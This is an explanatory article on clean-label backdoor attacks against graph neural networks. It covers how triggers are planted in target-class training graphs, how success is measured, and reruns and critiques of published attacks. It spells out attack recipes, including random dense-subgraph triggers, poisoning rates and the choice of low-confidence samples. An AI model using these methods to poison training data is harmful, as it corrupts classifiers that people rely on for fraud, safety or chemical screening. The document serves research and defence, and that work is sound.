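# Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Data

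## What is a clean-label backdoor in graph data?

In a backdoor attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker plants a small pattern, called the trigger, in some of the training examples. The trained model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, and then it predicts a class the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker plants the trigger only in examples that already belong to the target class and changes no labels. Graph researchers adopted the clean-label approach from image classification.

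Graph data is anything recorded as a network, such as molecules, citations, payments or user accounts. *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Xu and Picek, 2022) gives the example of a network of Bitcoin transactions, where a backdoor could make a model classify an illegal transaction as benign.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. Each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, an edge joins two papers when one cites the other, and the features record which words a paper contains. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds.

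A graph neural network (GNN) computes a vector for each node, its representation, by repeatedly combining the node's own vector with those of its neighbours. Researchers call this message passing. After two rounds a node's vector depends on everything within two edges of it, after three rounds on everything within three. The standard example is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Each of its layers applies the rule

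$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ has one row per node and starts out as the raw features. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, plus a 1 linking each node to itself, so that a node keeps part of its own vector. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix that counts each node's links, the self-link included. Training adjusts the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. For a single node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$ and link count $\tilde{d}_v$, the rule comes down to

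$$h_v' = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_u W}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}}\right)$$

Suppose four papers A, B, C and D are linked in a ring (A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A), and $W$ is 1. Each paper's only feature is the number of times the word "neuron" occurs in it, which is 6, 3, 0 and 0 respectively. Every paper has two neighbours and a self-link, so every link count is 3 and every divisor is $\sqrt{3 \times 3} = 3$. The new value of A is (6 + 3 + 0)/3 = 3. B also gets 3, C gets 1 and D gets 2. A second layer gives A the value (3 + 3 + 2)/3, about 2.67, which also depends on C, two steps away.

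An attacker now adds a fifth paper, T, which contains the word 12 times and whose only edge is to A. A's link count rises to 4, and T's is 2. A's first-layer value becomes $6/4 + 3/\sqrt{12} + 0 + 12/\sqrt{8}$, about 6.6 instead of 3, although the attacker has not changed A's text. Anyone who can give a node a new neighbour can change that node's representation, and many graph backdoors rely on this.

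Three other architectures turn up again and again as victims:

- The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, replaces GCN's fixed divisors with weights that it learns to compute from the features of both nodes, so one neighbour can count for more than another.
- The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, adds up the neighbours' vectors without dividing and passes the total through a small neural network, which lets it tell two identical neighbours from three.
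- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, draws a fixed-size random sample of neighbours and places the combined result next to the node's own vector instead of blending the two.

### Two tasks, eight datasets

In node classification, the data is typically one large graph, and the model predicts a label for each node from that node's final vector. An attacker poisons individual nodes in the same graph as the clean nodes. In graph classification, the data is a collection of small graphs, and the model predicts one label for each graph. To do this, it needs an extra step called the readout, which pools all of a graph's node vectors into one, for instance by summing them. Each poisoned sample in this task is a separate graph.

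Most experiments on these attacks use some of the following datasets.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Size | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | topic of a paper | 2,708 nodes, 5,429 edges | 7 |
| Citeseer | topic of a paper | 3,327 nodes, 4,732 edges | 6 |
| Pubmed | topic of a paper | 19,717 nodes, 44,338 edges | 3 |
| Flickr | category of an image | 89,250 nodes, 899,756 edges | 7 |
| Arxiv | subject area of a computer science paper | 169,343 nodes, 1,166,243 edges | 40 |
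| MUTAG | whether a molecule causes mutations | 188 graphs, 17.9 nodes on average | 2 |
| NCI1 | whether a compound acts against cancer cells | 4,110 graphs, 29.9 nodes on average | 2 |
| PROTEINS | whether a protein is an enzyme | 1,113 graphs, 39.1 nodes on average | 2 |

Kipf and Welling list the sizes of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Arxiv belongs to the *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of larger datasets. One reason to prefer it, given in *Graph Signal Recovery Using Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2020), is that graphs as small as the other three make it hard to evaluate data-hungry models rigorously. The figures for NCI1 and PROTEINS come from *TUDataset* (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020), and those for MUTAG come from Xu and colleagues.

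In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026) list PROTEINS with 600 graphs and six classes, which are the figures for ENZYMES, another dataset in the same collection. This is probably an error in their table, because they report a clean accuracy of about 72% on PROTEINS, and in tests by Morris and colleagues GIN reached 72% on PROTEINS but only 39% on ENZYMES.

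### The attack, with and without false labels

In a toy example, a training set contains six molecules. Three cause mutations and contain a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms). The other three are harmless and have no nitro group. The attacker wants the model to classify dangerous molecules as harmless, so "harmless" is the target class. The trigger is a group of four atoms, each bonded to the other three, which is rare in real molecules. The attacker can tamper with at most two graphs, a limit called the poisoning budget.

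| Graph | Nitro group | Original label | Label-flipping attack | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | mutagenic | trigger added, label now "harmless" | untouched |
| 2 | yes | mutagenic | trigger added, label now "harmless" | untouched |
| 3 | yes | mutagenic | untouched | untouched |
| 4 | no | harmless | untouched | trigger added, label still "harmless" |
| 5 | no | harmless | untouched | trigger added, label still "harmless" |
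| 6 | no | harmless | untouched | untouched |

The older method is the label-flipping attack, which some papers call dirty-label. The attacker adds the knot to graphs 1 and 2 and relabels both as harmless. The victim then trains a model on the six graphs as usual. Graphs 1, 2 and 3 all contain a nitro group, but only graph 3 is labeled "mutagenic", and the knot distinguishes the other two. To fit its training data, the model has to learn to predict "harmless" when a graph contains the knot, even if it also contains a nitro group. Later the attacker adds the knot to a new mutagenic molecule and submits it, and the model classifies it as harmless.

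In the clean-label attack, the attacker adds the same knot to graphs 4 and 5, which were already harmless, and leaves the labels unchanged. Training proceeds as before. Because the knot now occurs only in harmless graphs, the model may learn to treat it as a sign of harmlessness. To activate the backdoor, the attacker again adds the knot to a mutagenic molecule, hoping the knot will outweigh the nitro group. This may fail because no training graph contains both, and the model could have fitted all six labels using nitro groups alone.

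Clean labels help the attacker when someone inspects the data. A chemist who compares each label with its molecule will notice that graphs 1 and 2 are labelled "harmless" even though both have a nitro group. After the clean-label attack, however, the same chemist finds that all six labels match their molecules. Xu and Picek describe how a defender could automate the comparison with GNNExplainer, a tool that picks out the part of a graph on which a prediction most depends. The defender first collects the typical substructures of each class, then flags any graph that lacks those of its own class. Xu and Picek left testing this check against their attack for future work. Meguro, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Clean Label Backdoor Attack to Graph Neural Networks*, also expect relabelled graphs to stand out because their content does not match that of genuine members of the target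 class. A clean-label attack only gets past checks for wrong labels, so anyone who searches for odd structures can still find the knot in graphs 4 and 5.

Often the attacker has no access to the labels. Zhang and colleagues give the example of fake-account detection on Twitter, where the platform's own annotators assign the labels and a protected back-end system stores them. An outsider can change the graph by opening accounts and following people, but cannot edit the labels.

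An attacker who leaves the labels unchanged can also poison no more samples than the target class has in the training set. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled nodes per class in their citation networks. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on Pubmed with 100 to 300 poisoned nodes, all from one class, which requires a much larger labelled set. Researchers also disagree about which target-class samples a clean-label attack may use. Meguro and colleagues accept only those that the attacker's own model already classifies correctly.

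### What counts as success

The attacker has two goals. Inputs with the trigger should go to the target class, and inputs without it should get the same prediction as before. Meguro and colleagues write them, for graph classification, as

$$F_{\theta'}(G_s^{g}) = y_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_{\theta'}(G_s) = F_{\theta_c}(G_s)$$

$$\text{where} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}\left(F_\theta,\; D_{\text{train}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}\right)$$

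$G_s$ is a graph from outside the target class, $G_s^{g}$ is the same graph with the trigger $g$ added, and $y_t$ is the target class. $F_{\theta_c}$ is the model the victim would have obtained from clean data, and $F_{\theta'}$ is the backdoored one. The last line defines $\theta'$ as the parameters that minimise the training loss $L_{\text{train}}$ on clean and poisoned data together. The victim runs this minimisation, and the attacker supplies only the poisoned samples $D_{\text{poison}}$ and the trigger. In a clean-label attack, $D_{\text{poison}}$ consists entirely of target-class graphs with their original labels. For node classification, the same formulas hold with a node and its surroundings in place of the graph.

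Two measures correspond to the two goals. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the backdoored model assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[F_{\theta'}(G_i^{g}) = y_t\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Xu and Picek compute the sum only over test graphs from outside the target class, because including target-class graphs can inflate the result. For example, if half of the test graphs belong to the target class and every graph is counted, the attack would score 50% against a perfectly accurate model that ignores the trigger. Leaving out the target class gives the correct score of 0%.

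The attack success rate (ASR) is rarely zero even when an attack fails, because ordinary models make mistakes. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GIN classified about 76% of PROTEINS graphs correctly. PROTEINS has only two classes, so every misclassified graph from outside the target class is assigned to the target class. If the errors fall evenly on both classes, an attack with no effect would still show an ASR of about 24%. On Arxiv, which has 40 classes, errors can be spread over many more classes, so this baseline is usually far lower.

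The clean accuracy drop is the accuracy of the clean model minus that of the backdoored model, both measured on test data without triggers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report 83.78% for a GCN on Cora before their attack and 83.59% after it, a drop of 0.19 percentage points. The measure is looser than the second goal, which requires the same prediction on every clean input. The drop would be zero even if the backdoored model got some inputs wrong that the clean model got right, as long as it got equally many right that the clean model got wrong.

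### What the attacker knows and can do

Published attacks differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the victim model's parameters and training data, which Meguro and colleagues treat as the worst case for the victim. Their gray-box attacker knows the training graphs but nothing about the model, so the attacker trains a surrogate model, designs the trigger on it and hopes the trigger also works on the victim. In this setting, the surrogate always has a different architecture from the victim, with GIN used when the victim is GCN and GCN when the victim is GIN.

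In Zhang and colleagues' black-box attack, the attacker also uses a surrogate model, doesn't know the victim model's architecture or settings, and has only part of the training data. They consider this realistic for social networks, where anyone can collect much of the data from public pages. The attacker can't see the victim model in either paper, so "gray-box" and "black-box" here differ in how much data the attacker has. Some attacks need no model. Xu and Picek generate their trigger at random, so their attacker needs only access to the training set.

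Whatever the attacker knows, they must both poison the training data and be able to add the trigger at test time to the node or graph that the model should get wrong, because the backdoor does nothing until an input carries the trigger. How hard this is depends on the trigger. Zhang and colleagues argue that on a social or payment network an attacker can easily register new accounts and connect them to others, whereas changing the attributes or connections of existing users is much harder. With molecules, it depends on what the victim accepts. Someone who submits a data file can write a tightly connected group of four atoms into it, but someone who must submit a physical sample needs a compound that really contains that group.

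## Why is a backdoor harder to plant when the labels stay correct?

A model learns whatever helps it fit its training labels. If the labels are correct, the ordinary features of each sample are usually enough to predict them, so the trigger adds little. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) made this argument for images and tested it in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. Graph researchers have since made a similar argument about nodes and their neighbours.

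### The argument from images

Turner and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. Their trigger was a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner. With false labels, 75 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor. When they poisoned only images from the target class and kept the correct labels, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes, even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the class.

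Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant because of how training adjusts a model. The usual loss for one sample is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that sample's label. Its slope with respect to the label's score is $-(1-p)$, so a sample pushes the score up with strength $1-p$. Samples whose labels the model already predicts confidently hardly push it.

In the molecule example, suppose the model has already learned to look for the nitro group. It gives "harmless" a probability of 0.99 for molecules without the group and 0.01 for molecules with it. The clean-label attack puts the knot in graph 4, which has no nitro group and is correctly labeled "harmless", so the push is 0.01. The label-flipping attack puts the knot in graph 1, which has a nitro group but is falsely labeled "harmless", so the push is 0.99, or 99 times as strong.

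The trigger can still gain some weight in the clean-label attack. Early in training, the model relies on neither the trigger nor the ordinary features, so its predicted probability $p$ is near 0.5 for every graph, and both gain weight together. But ordinary features have an advantage because they typically occur in far more training samples than the trigger does.

### Making the ordinary features less useful

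Turner and colleagues got around the problem by making the poisoned images harder to classify before they added the trigger. In one version, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces realistic images, to blend each image slightly with one from another class. In the other, they changed the pixels in the direction that most increased the loss of a separately trained classifier:

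$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x', y, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the classifier's parameters. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the new image close enough to the original that a person would still agree with the label. With this method, 75 poisoned images gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes. Larger changes raised the ASR but made the labels less plausible.

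Turner and colleagues also checked whether the model was relying on the trigger. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the loss on those images stayed high throughout training, so the model had not learned to recognise them by their ordinary features. When they poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class, the model got every clean test image of that class wrong because it depended entirely on the trigger.

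The attack can fail if the images are too hard to classify, however. A little random noise made it stronger, but a lot made it fail. Turner and colleagues suggest that when an image has almost no recognisable content left, the model can fit its label by learning only a weak link between the trigger and the class. That link would then be too weak to change the prediction at test time, when the image clearly shows something else. This may also be why changing the pixels worked better than blending with the GAN. Blending made the images blurry, whereas changing the pixels added features of a wrong class, which the trigger had to outweigh during training.

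It is less clear whether the remedy works on graphs. In *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (2025), researchers tested it on the NCI1 compounds. They added or removed edges to increase a model's loss on the correct label, then inserted a random subgraph as the trigger. When they inserted only the trigger at test time, the ASR was clearly lower than in the same attack without edge changes. When they also made the edge changes at test time, the ASR rose slightly above that baseline. Their explanation is that message passing spreads the effect of each changed edge, so the model learns the changes as part of the trigger.

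Zhang and colleagues had more success adapting a method from video classification, which also perturbs the target-class samples before adding an optimised trigger. Their graph version uses a trigger made of node features and reached an ASR of 93% to 95% on NCI1. They did not report results without the perturbation, so the trigger may account for most of this success. Still, the failure with edges doesn't rule out perturbation for every kind of graph attack.

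The choice of samples gives some further support to the argument about learning. In the NCI1 experiments with edges and random subgraphs, clean-label attacks worked better when the researchers poisoned target-class graphs that a model classified with low confidence. Label-flipping attacks worked best with graphs from other classes that the model classified with high confidence. In both cases, the model assigns a low probability to the label on the poisoned graph, so the push $1-p$ is large.

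### When the neighbours already give the answer

Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, give the same explanation for graphs: the poisoned nodes all come from the target class, so the model tends to learn their original features rather than the trigger. In node classification, the model also learns from the features of a node's neighbours. In a citation network, for example, a paper about neural networks mostly cites others on the same topic, and message passing mixes their features into its representation. If an attacker attaches a trigger to that paper without changing its "neural networks" label, the model can predict the label from the clean neighbours alone.

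Clean neighbours also weaken the trigger at test time. Suppose the attacker attaches one trigger node to a genetics paper that has four clean neighbours. If the model takes a plain average over the five neighbours, the trigger contributes one fifth of the result, and the other four contribute features that indicate genetics. A trained model can give unusual features more weight, but only if the trigger affected training enough for the model to learn those weights.

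Zhang and colleagues measure this with the trigger importance rate (IRT). For each poisoned node, an explanation tool such as GNNExplainer ranks the surrounding nodes by how much they matter to the prediction. The researchers then count how many trigger nodes are among the top $k$:

$$\text{IRT} = \frac{\text{number of trigger nodes among the top } k \text{ nodes}}{\text{number of poisoned nodes}}$$

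An experiment on Cora, with $k = 3$, compared a random subgraph trigger with three label-flipping attacks, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, rerun under clean-label rules and marked "-C". GTA trains a generator that makes a separate trigger for each node. UGBA also makes the trigger nodes resemble the nodes they attach to, and DPGBA uses a detector to keep the trigger nodes' features within the normal range of the data. The table lists the IRT and the attack success rate (ASR) against a GCN.

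| Attack | IRT on Cora (top 3) | ASR on Cora (GCN) |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 12.3% | 18.22% |
| GTA-C | 21.0% | 32.45% |
| DPGBA-C | 33.8% | 59.55% |
| UGBA-C | 42.4% | 68.32% |

The order is the same in both columns, but even UGBA-C has an IRT below one half. These results are for node classification. Random subgraphs can do much better in the classification of whole graphs, where Xu and Picek reported high success rates.

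### Theorem 1 and its proof

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the link. Their Theorem 1 puts an upper limit on the probability that a model $f$ assigns a node $v_i$ carrying the trigger to the target class $y_t$:

$$P(f(v_i) = y_t) \le 2d \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\deg_i\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\|\mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_i}\|_2^2}{2\,d\,S^2}\right)$$

The node has $\deg_i$ neighbours and belongs to class $y_i$. It has $d$ features, none larger than $S$ in absolute value. The class centres $\mu_{y_i}$ and $\mu_{y_t}$ are the average feature vectors of each class, and $\gamma$ is the IRT. The limit falls when the node has more neighbours or the class centres are further apart, and rises with the IRT. According to this analysis, a trigger with a low IRT is unlikely to succeed.

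The four-step proof covers a single GCN layer without its nonlinear function. It assumes that every node has the same number of neighbours, that the features are independent, and that all clean neighbours of $v_i$ share its class.

1. **Find the average representation.** A share $\gamma$ of the neighbours are trigger nodes, and Zhang and colleagues take their features to average out at the target-class centre. The clean neighbours average out at the centre of the node's own class. With the layer's weights $W$, this gives
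$$E[h_i] = (1-\gamma)\,W\mu_{y_i} + \gamma\,W\mu_{y_t}$$
If $\gamma$ is 0.2, the average representation lies one fifth of the way from the node's own class centre to the target centre.

2. **Measure the remaining distance.** The distance from that point to the target centre is $(1-\gamma)\,\|W\mu_{y_t} - W\mu_{y_i}\|_2$. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the actual representation $h_i$ ends up very close to the target centre. Random variation in the neighbours' features therefore has to cover almost all of the remaining distance.

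3. **Limit the random variation.** Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent, bounded numbers strays far from its expected value. Applied to every feature, it gives
$$P(\|h_i - E[h_i]\|_2 \ge t) \le 2d \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\deg_i\,t^2}{2\,\rho(W)^2\,S^2\,d}\right)$$
where $\rho(W)$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The factor $2d$ appears because any of the $d$ features can stray upwards or downwards.

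4. **Put the distance into the inequality.** Zhang and colleagues set $t$ to the distance from step 2, then cancel $W$ against $\rho(W)$ to reach the theorem.

The inequality in step 3 comes from *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021), where Ma, Shah and colleagues proved it to explain why a GCN gives similar representations to nodes of the same class. Zhang and colleagues add the trigger, which moves the average towards the target class.

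### Does the theorem hold up?

On Cora the limit is too high to mean anything. Each of the 1,433 features is 0 or 1, depending on whether a word occurs in the paper, so $S = 1$. The average node has about four neighbours. The squared distance between two class centres can't exceed 1,433, and it reaches that value only if each word occurs in every paper of one of the two classes and in no paper of the other. Even with this unrealistic separation and an IRT of zero, the theorem gives

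$$2 \times 1433 \times \exp\left(-\frac{4 \times 1433}{2 \times 1433}\right) = 2866 \times e^{-2} \approx 388$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so an upper limit of 388 rules nothing out. With the measured IRTs, the limit is about 615 for the random subgraph and 1,476 for UGBA-C. This difference can't explain why one attack succeeds more often than the other.

Real class centres are also much closer together. If papers in each class contained an average of 20 of the words, the squared distance between the centres would be at most 40, and a node would need more than 570 neighbours before the limit fell below 1.

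The last lines of the proof also contain mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues insert the distance from step 2 into the inequality, they drop the factor $(1-\gamma)^2$, and their final line doesn't contain the IRT. This is easy to repair by carrying the factor through to the end.

Cancelling $W$ is a more serious problem. The proof replaces $\|W(\mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_i})\|_2$ with the product of the norm of $W$ and the distance between the centres. That product is at least as large as the original, and often larger, as can happen when $W$ shrinks the features that separate the two classes. The replacement can therefore make the limit lower than the proof justifies. A valid version has to keep $\|W(\mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_i})\|_2^2 / \rho(W)^2$ in the exponent, which makes the limit even higher.

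The condition for success is also stricter than the classifier's rule. In the proof, the classifier assigns a node to the class with the nearest centre, so the representation only has to pass the midpoint between the two centres. From the average position, the midpoint is $(\tfrac{1}{2}-\gamma)\,\|W(\mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_i})\|_2$ away, not $(1-\gamma)$ times the distance between the centres. When $\gamma$ is above one half, the average representation is already on the target's side.

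A small example shows that the theorem can then be false. Suppose each node has one feature, equal to 0 in the original class and 1 in the target class, and $W = 1$. A node has 100 neighbours, of which 60 are trigger nodes with the value 1 and 40 are clean nodes with the value 0. Its representation is 0.6, which is nearer to 1 than to 0, so the classifier always chooses the target class. Under the theorem, the probability of this is no more than $2e^{-8}$, or about 0.07%. Replacing $1-\gamma$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}-\gamma$ and requiring $\gamma < \tfrac{1}{2}$ would fix the theorem, but on Cora it raises the limit from 388 to at least 1,738.

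Even a corrected theorem would describe a different quantity from the IRT in the table. In the proof, $\gamma$ is the share of a node's neighbours that belong to the trigger, which the attacker fixes by adding edges. The measured IRT depends on what the model has learned. Two triggers with the same number of nodes and the same connections have the same $\gamma$, but one can affect the trained model's predictions far more than the other. Zhang and colleagues define the two quantities as equal, but their ranges can differ. If all three nodes of a trigger are in the top three for every poisoned node, the formula for IRT gives 300%, whereas a share of neighbours can't exceed 100%.

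The theorem also doesn't explain why correct labels make the attack harder. It doesn't involve the labels of the poisoned training nodes, so the same limit would apply to a label-flipping attack. The trigger nodes in the proof don't need a special pattern either, because their features are typical of the target class. A corrected version would show that a few ordinary target-class neighbours rarely change the prediction for a node with many neighbours of its own class. This reasonably explains how clean neighbours counteract a trigger at test time, but it leaves out the training that creates a backdoor.

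### The measured link between importance and success

The measurements are better evidence than the theorem and don't depend on it. Besides the results on Cora, Zhang and colleagues used GNNExplainer to compare UGBA-C and DPGBA-C with their own attack, BA-Logic, which trains its trigger to matter more than the clean neighbours. They ran the comparison on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and Arxiv, averaging the results over GCN, GAT and GIN. BA-Logic's triggers mostly had importance scores near the maximum, while most scores for the other two attacks were in the lower range. BA-Logic also had the highest ASR on all four datasets.

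This doesn't show that a trigger's importance causes the attack to succeed. If a model predicts the target class because of a trigger, a good explanation tool should rank that trigger highly, so the IRT may partly measure whether the backdoor worked. The attacks also differ in how they build their triggers and, in some cases, in which nodes they poison.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the link depends on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. Homophily is usually measured as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. The proof assumes that all of a node's clean neighbours share its class. This is often untrue, but clean neighbours can be informative even when their classes differ. Ma and colleagues tested a GCN on Chameleon, a graph in which only 23% of edges join nodes of the same class. It classified about 68% of nodes correctly, against 48%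 for a network that ignored the edges. They argue that performance depends on whether nodes of one class have a similar mix of neighbours, and whether this mix differs from that of other classes.

Zhang and colleagues generated synthetic versions of Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and Arxiv with different levels of homophily and ran BA-Logic on each. Clean accuracy changed considerably with homophily, but the ASR stayed high and the IRT followed it closely. So, at least for this attack, the link between IRT and ASR isn't limited to graphs where neighbours mostly share a label. But BA-Logic raises the trigger's importance by design and succeeded at every level of homophily, so the test gives little information about what happens when importance is low.

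The best evidence that importance matters is an experiment on BA-Logic. Zhang and colleagues removed the part of its training objective that makes the trigger outweigh the clean neighbours, and kept the rest of the attack. The attack success rate fell by a large margin on both Pubmed and Arxiv.

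## Is a random subgraph enough to backdoor whole-graph classification?

In the first clean-label attack on graphs, Xu and Picek put one random pattern of edges into graphs of the target class. They did not make the poisoned samples harder to classify, a step Turner and colleagues had needed for images, yet they reported attack success rates (ASRs) of 85% to 98%. Researchers who later reran the attack got much lower rates, in one case 13%. A random subgraph sometimes works, but the original figures are probably not typical.

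### How the attack works

The trigger comes from a label-flipping attack by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, the first backdoor attack on GNNs. Xu and Picek kept the random subgraph and dropped the false labels. Their attack has six steps:

1. Start with a GNN that has already learned from the clean training data.
2. Draw the trigger from the Erdős–Rényi model, which takes $s$ nodes and joins each pair with the same probability $\rho$. Xu and Picek set $s$ to 20% of the average number of nodes per graph and $\rho$ to 0.8. They draw the trigger once and use it in every poisoned graph.
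3. Pick training graphs at random from the target class, at a poisoning rate of 10%.
4. In each of these graphs, choose $s$ nodes at random and replace the connections among them with those of the trigger. The nodes keep their own features.
5. Put the rewired graphs back in place of the originals, with the same labels, and train the model further on the whole set.
6. At test time, rewire $s$ random nodes of a graph from another class in the same way.

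The description is unclear about whether the 10% refers to the whole training set or only to the target class. The training set of NCI1 compounds has 3,288 graphs, about half of them in the target class, so the attacker poisons about 329 graphs under the first reading and about 164 under the second.

An average NCI1 molecule has about 30 atoms and 32 bonds. The trigger therefore has 6 nodes, which form 15 pairs, and about $0.8 \times 15 = 12$ edges. Only 32 of the molecule's 435 pairs of atoms, or 7.4%, are bonded, compared with 80% of pairs in the trigger, so the trigger is almost eleven times as dense as the molecule around it.

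Six randomly chosen atoms share only about one bond on average. Rewiring them removes that bond and adds 12 edges, so the molecule goes from 32 edges to about 43. Each trigger atom then has about four neighbours inside the trigger and nearly two outside it. A carbon atom can form only four bonds, so many of the poisoned graphs describe molecules that can't exist.

### The original results

Xu and Picek tested the attack on NCI1 and MUTAG, with 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing.

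| Dataset | Model | ASR | Clean accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | GCN | 98.47% | 0.88 points |
| NCI1 | GIN | 97.62% | 1.01 points |
| MUTAG | GCN | 87.83% | 0.16 points |
| MUTAG | GIN | 84.86% | 2.24 points |

These results seem to contradict the argument, made for images, that a model has little need to learn the trigger when the labels are correct. Xu and Picek suggest that a GNN classifies a graph based on certain substructures, which they call explanation subgraphs. When the trigger appears in many target-class graphs, the model adds it to the substructures it associates with that class. Any graph that contains one of them then gets the target label. They attribute this to spare learning capacity, which lets the model learn the trigger even though it doesn't need it.

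They did not test this explanation, for example by checking whether GNNExplainer highlights the trigger in the backdoored model. The explanation also leaves out what happens at test time, when a graph contains both the trigger and the substructures of its own class. It doesn't explain why an image classifier, which also has spare capacity, wouldn't learn a corner pattern just as easily.

Trigger size is another possible explanation. Rewiring a fifth of the atoms can break up substructures that the model would otherwise use, which makes the trigger more useful during training. *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* gives some support for this with a test of a GCN on NCI1, in which the ASR rose as the trigger grew from 10% to 50% of the average graph. But a larger trigger also has more influence on the prediction at test time, so the experiment can't separate the two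 effects.

### The rerun by Meguro and colleagues

Meguro and colleagues reran the attack as a baseline for their own, which chooses different edges for each graph. They added two datasets, PROTEINS and DHFR, which contains 756 molecules. The table shows the ASR of the random trigger.

| Dataset | Model | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | GCN | 33.48% | 36.97% |
| NCI1 | GIN | 37.45% | 48.29% |
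| MUTAG | GCN | 13.11% | 18.94% |
| MUTAG | GIN | 21.05% | 33.68% |
| PROTEINS | GCN | 20.39% | 23.24% |
| PROTEINS | GIN | 30.49% | 28.10% |
| DHFR | GCN | 24.63% | 26.84% |
| DHFR | GIN | 35.62% | 50.65% |

Only one of the sixteen figures is above 50%. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% also helped little, adding at most about 20 percentage points.

The distinction between gray-box and white-box attacks matters even for a random trigger, because in Meguro and colleagues' setup the attacker's own model determines which graphs the attacker may poison.

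Meguro and colleagues conclude that Xu and Picek overestimated the attack and that their own stricter rules correct the error, but the two experiments differ in several other ways.

| | Xu and Picek | Meguro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs the attacker may poison | any in the target class | only those the attacker's model classifies correctly |
| Poisoning rate | 10% | 10%, or less if too few graphs qualify |
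| What counts as a success | a triggered graph from another class gets the target label | the same, but a clean model must have classified the graph correctly without the trigger |
| Training | a pretrained model trains further on the poisoned set | the model trains on clean and poisoned graphs; no pretraining described |
| Target class | not stated | the smaller class |
| Trigger size | 20% of the average graph | not stated |
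| Trigger density | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model | GCN and GIN, size not stated | GCN and GIN with two small layers and max pooling |

### How much do the stricter rules explain?

The rule for counting successes can lower the ASR considerably. On NCI1, the clean GCN of Meguro and colleagues was only 65.43% accurate. If it made equally many errors in both classes and the attacker added the trigger to every test graph outside the target class, about 35% of those graphs could never count as successes. Even a perfect attack would then score only about 65%.

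Under the same assumptions, if every excluded graph had counted as a success, the gray-box ASR on NCI1 would have been at most about 68% (33.48% + 34.57%) for GCN and about 67% for GIN. On MUTAG, the limits would have been about 38% for GCN and 42% for GIN. All four are far below the original results, so the counting rule probably explains only part of the difference.

The restriction on poisoned graphs could also matter. Clean accuracy on NCI1 is 65% to 71%, so roughly a third of randomly selected graphs would be misclassified. Such graphs push the model to learn the trigger, much as relabelled graphs do, and the restriction excludes them.

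The NCI1 experiments in *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* suggest how large this effect might be. Poisoning low-confidence graphs instead of random ones raised the ASR from 58.84% to 71.52% on GCN and from 76.65% to 82.33% on GIN. Choosing low-confidence graphs is different from removing misclassified ones, but these results show that selection alone can change the ASR by about 6 to 13 percentage points.

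Those experiments also test the original result better, because their random baseline has neither restriction. The attacker poisoned 10% of the samples with a five-node trigger of density 0.8, but the ASR on GCN was still about 40 points lower than Xu and Picek reported. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (Sun and Dai, 2025) reports a similar figure for the original settings with a poisoning rate of 3%.

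| Experiment on NCI1 | Poisoning rate | Trigger nodes | GCN | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Picek | 10% | about 6 | 98.47% | 97.62% |
| *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* | 10% | 5 | 58.84% | 76.65% |
| Sun and Dai | 3% | about 6 | 57.59% | not tested |
| Meguro and colleagues, gray-box | up to 10% | not stated | 33.48% | 37.45% |

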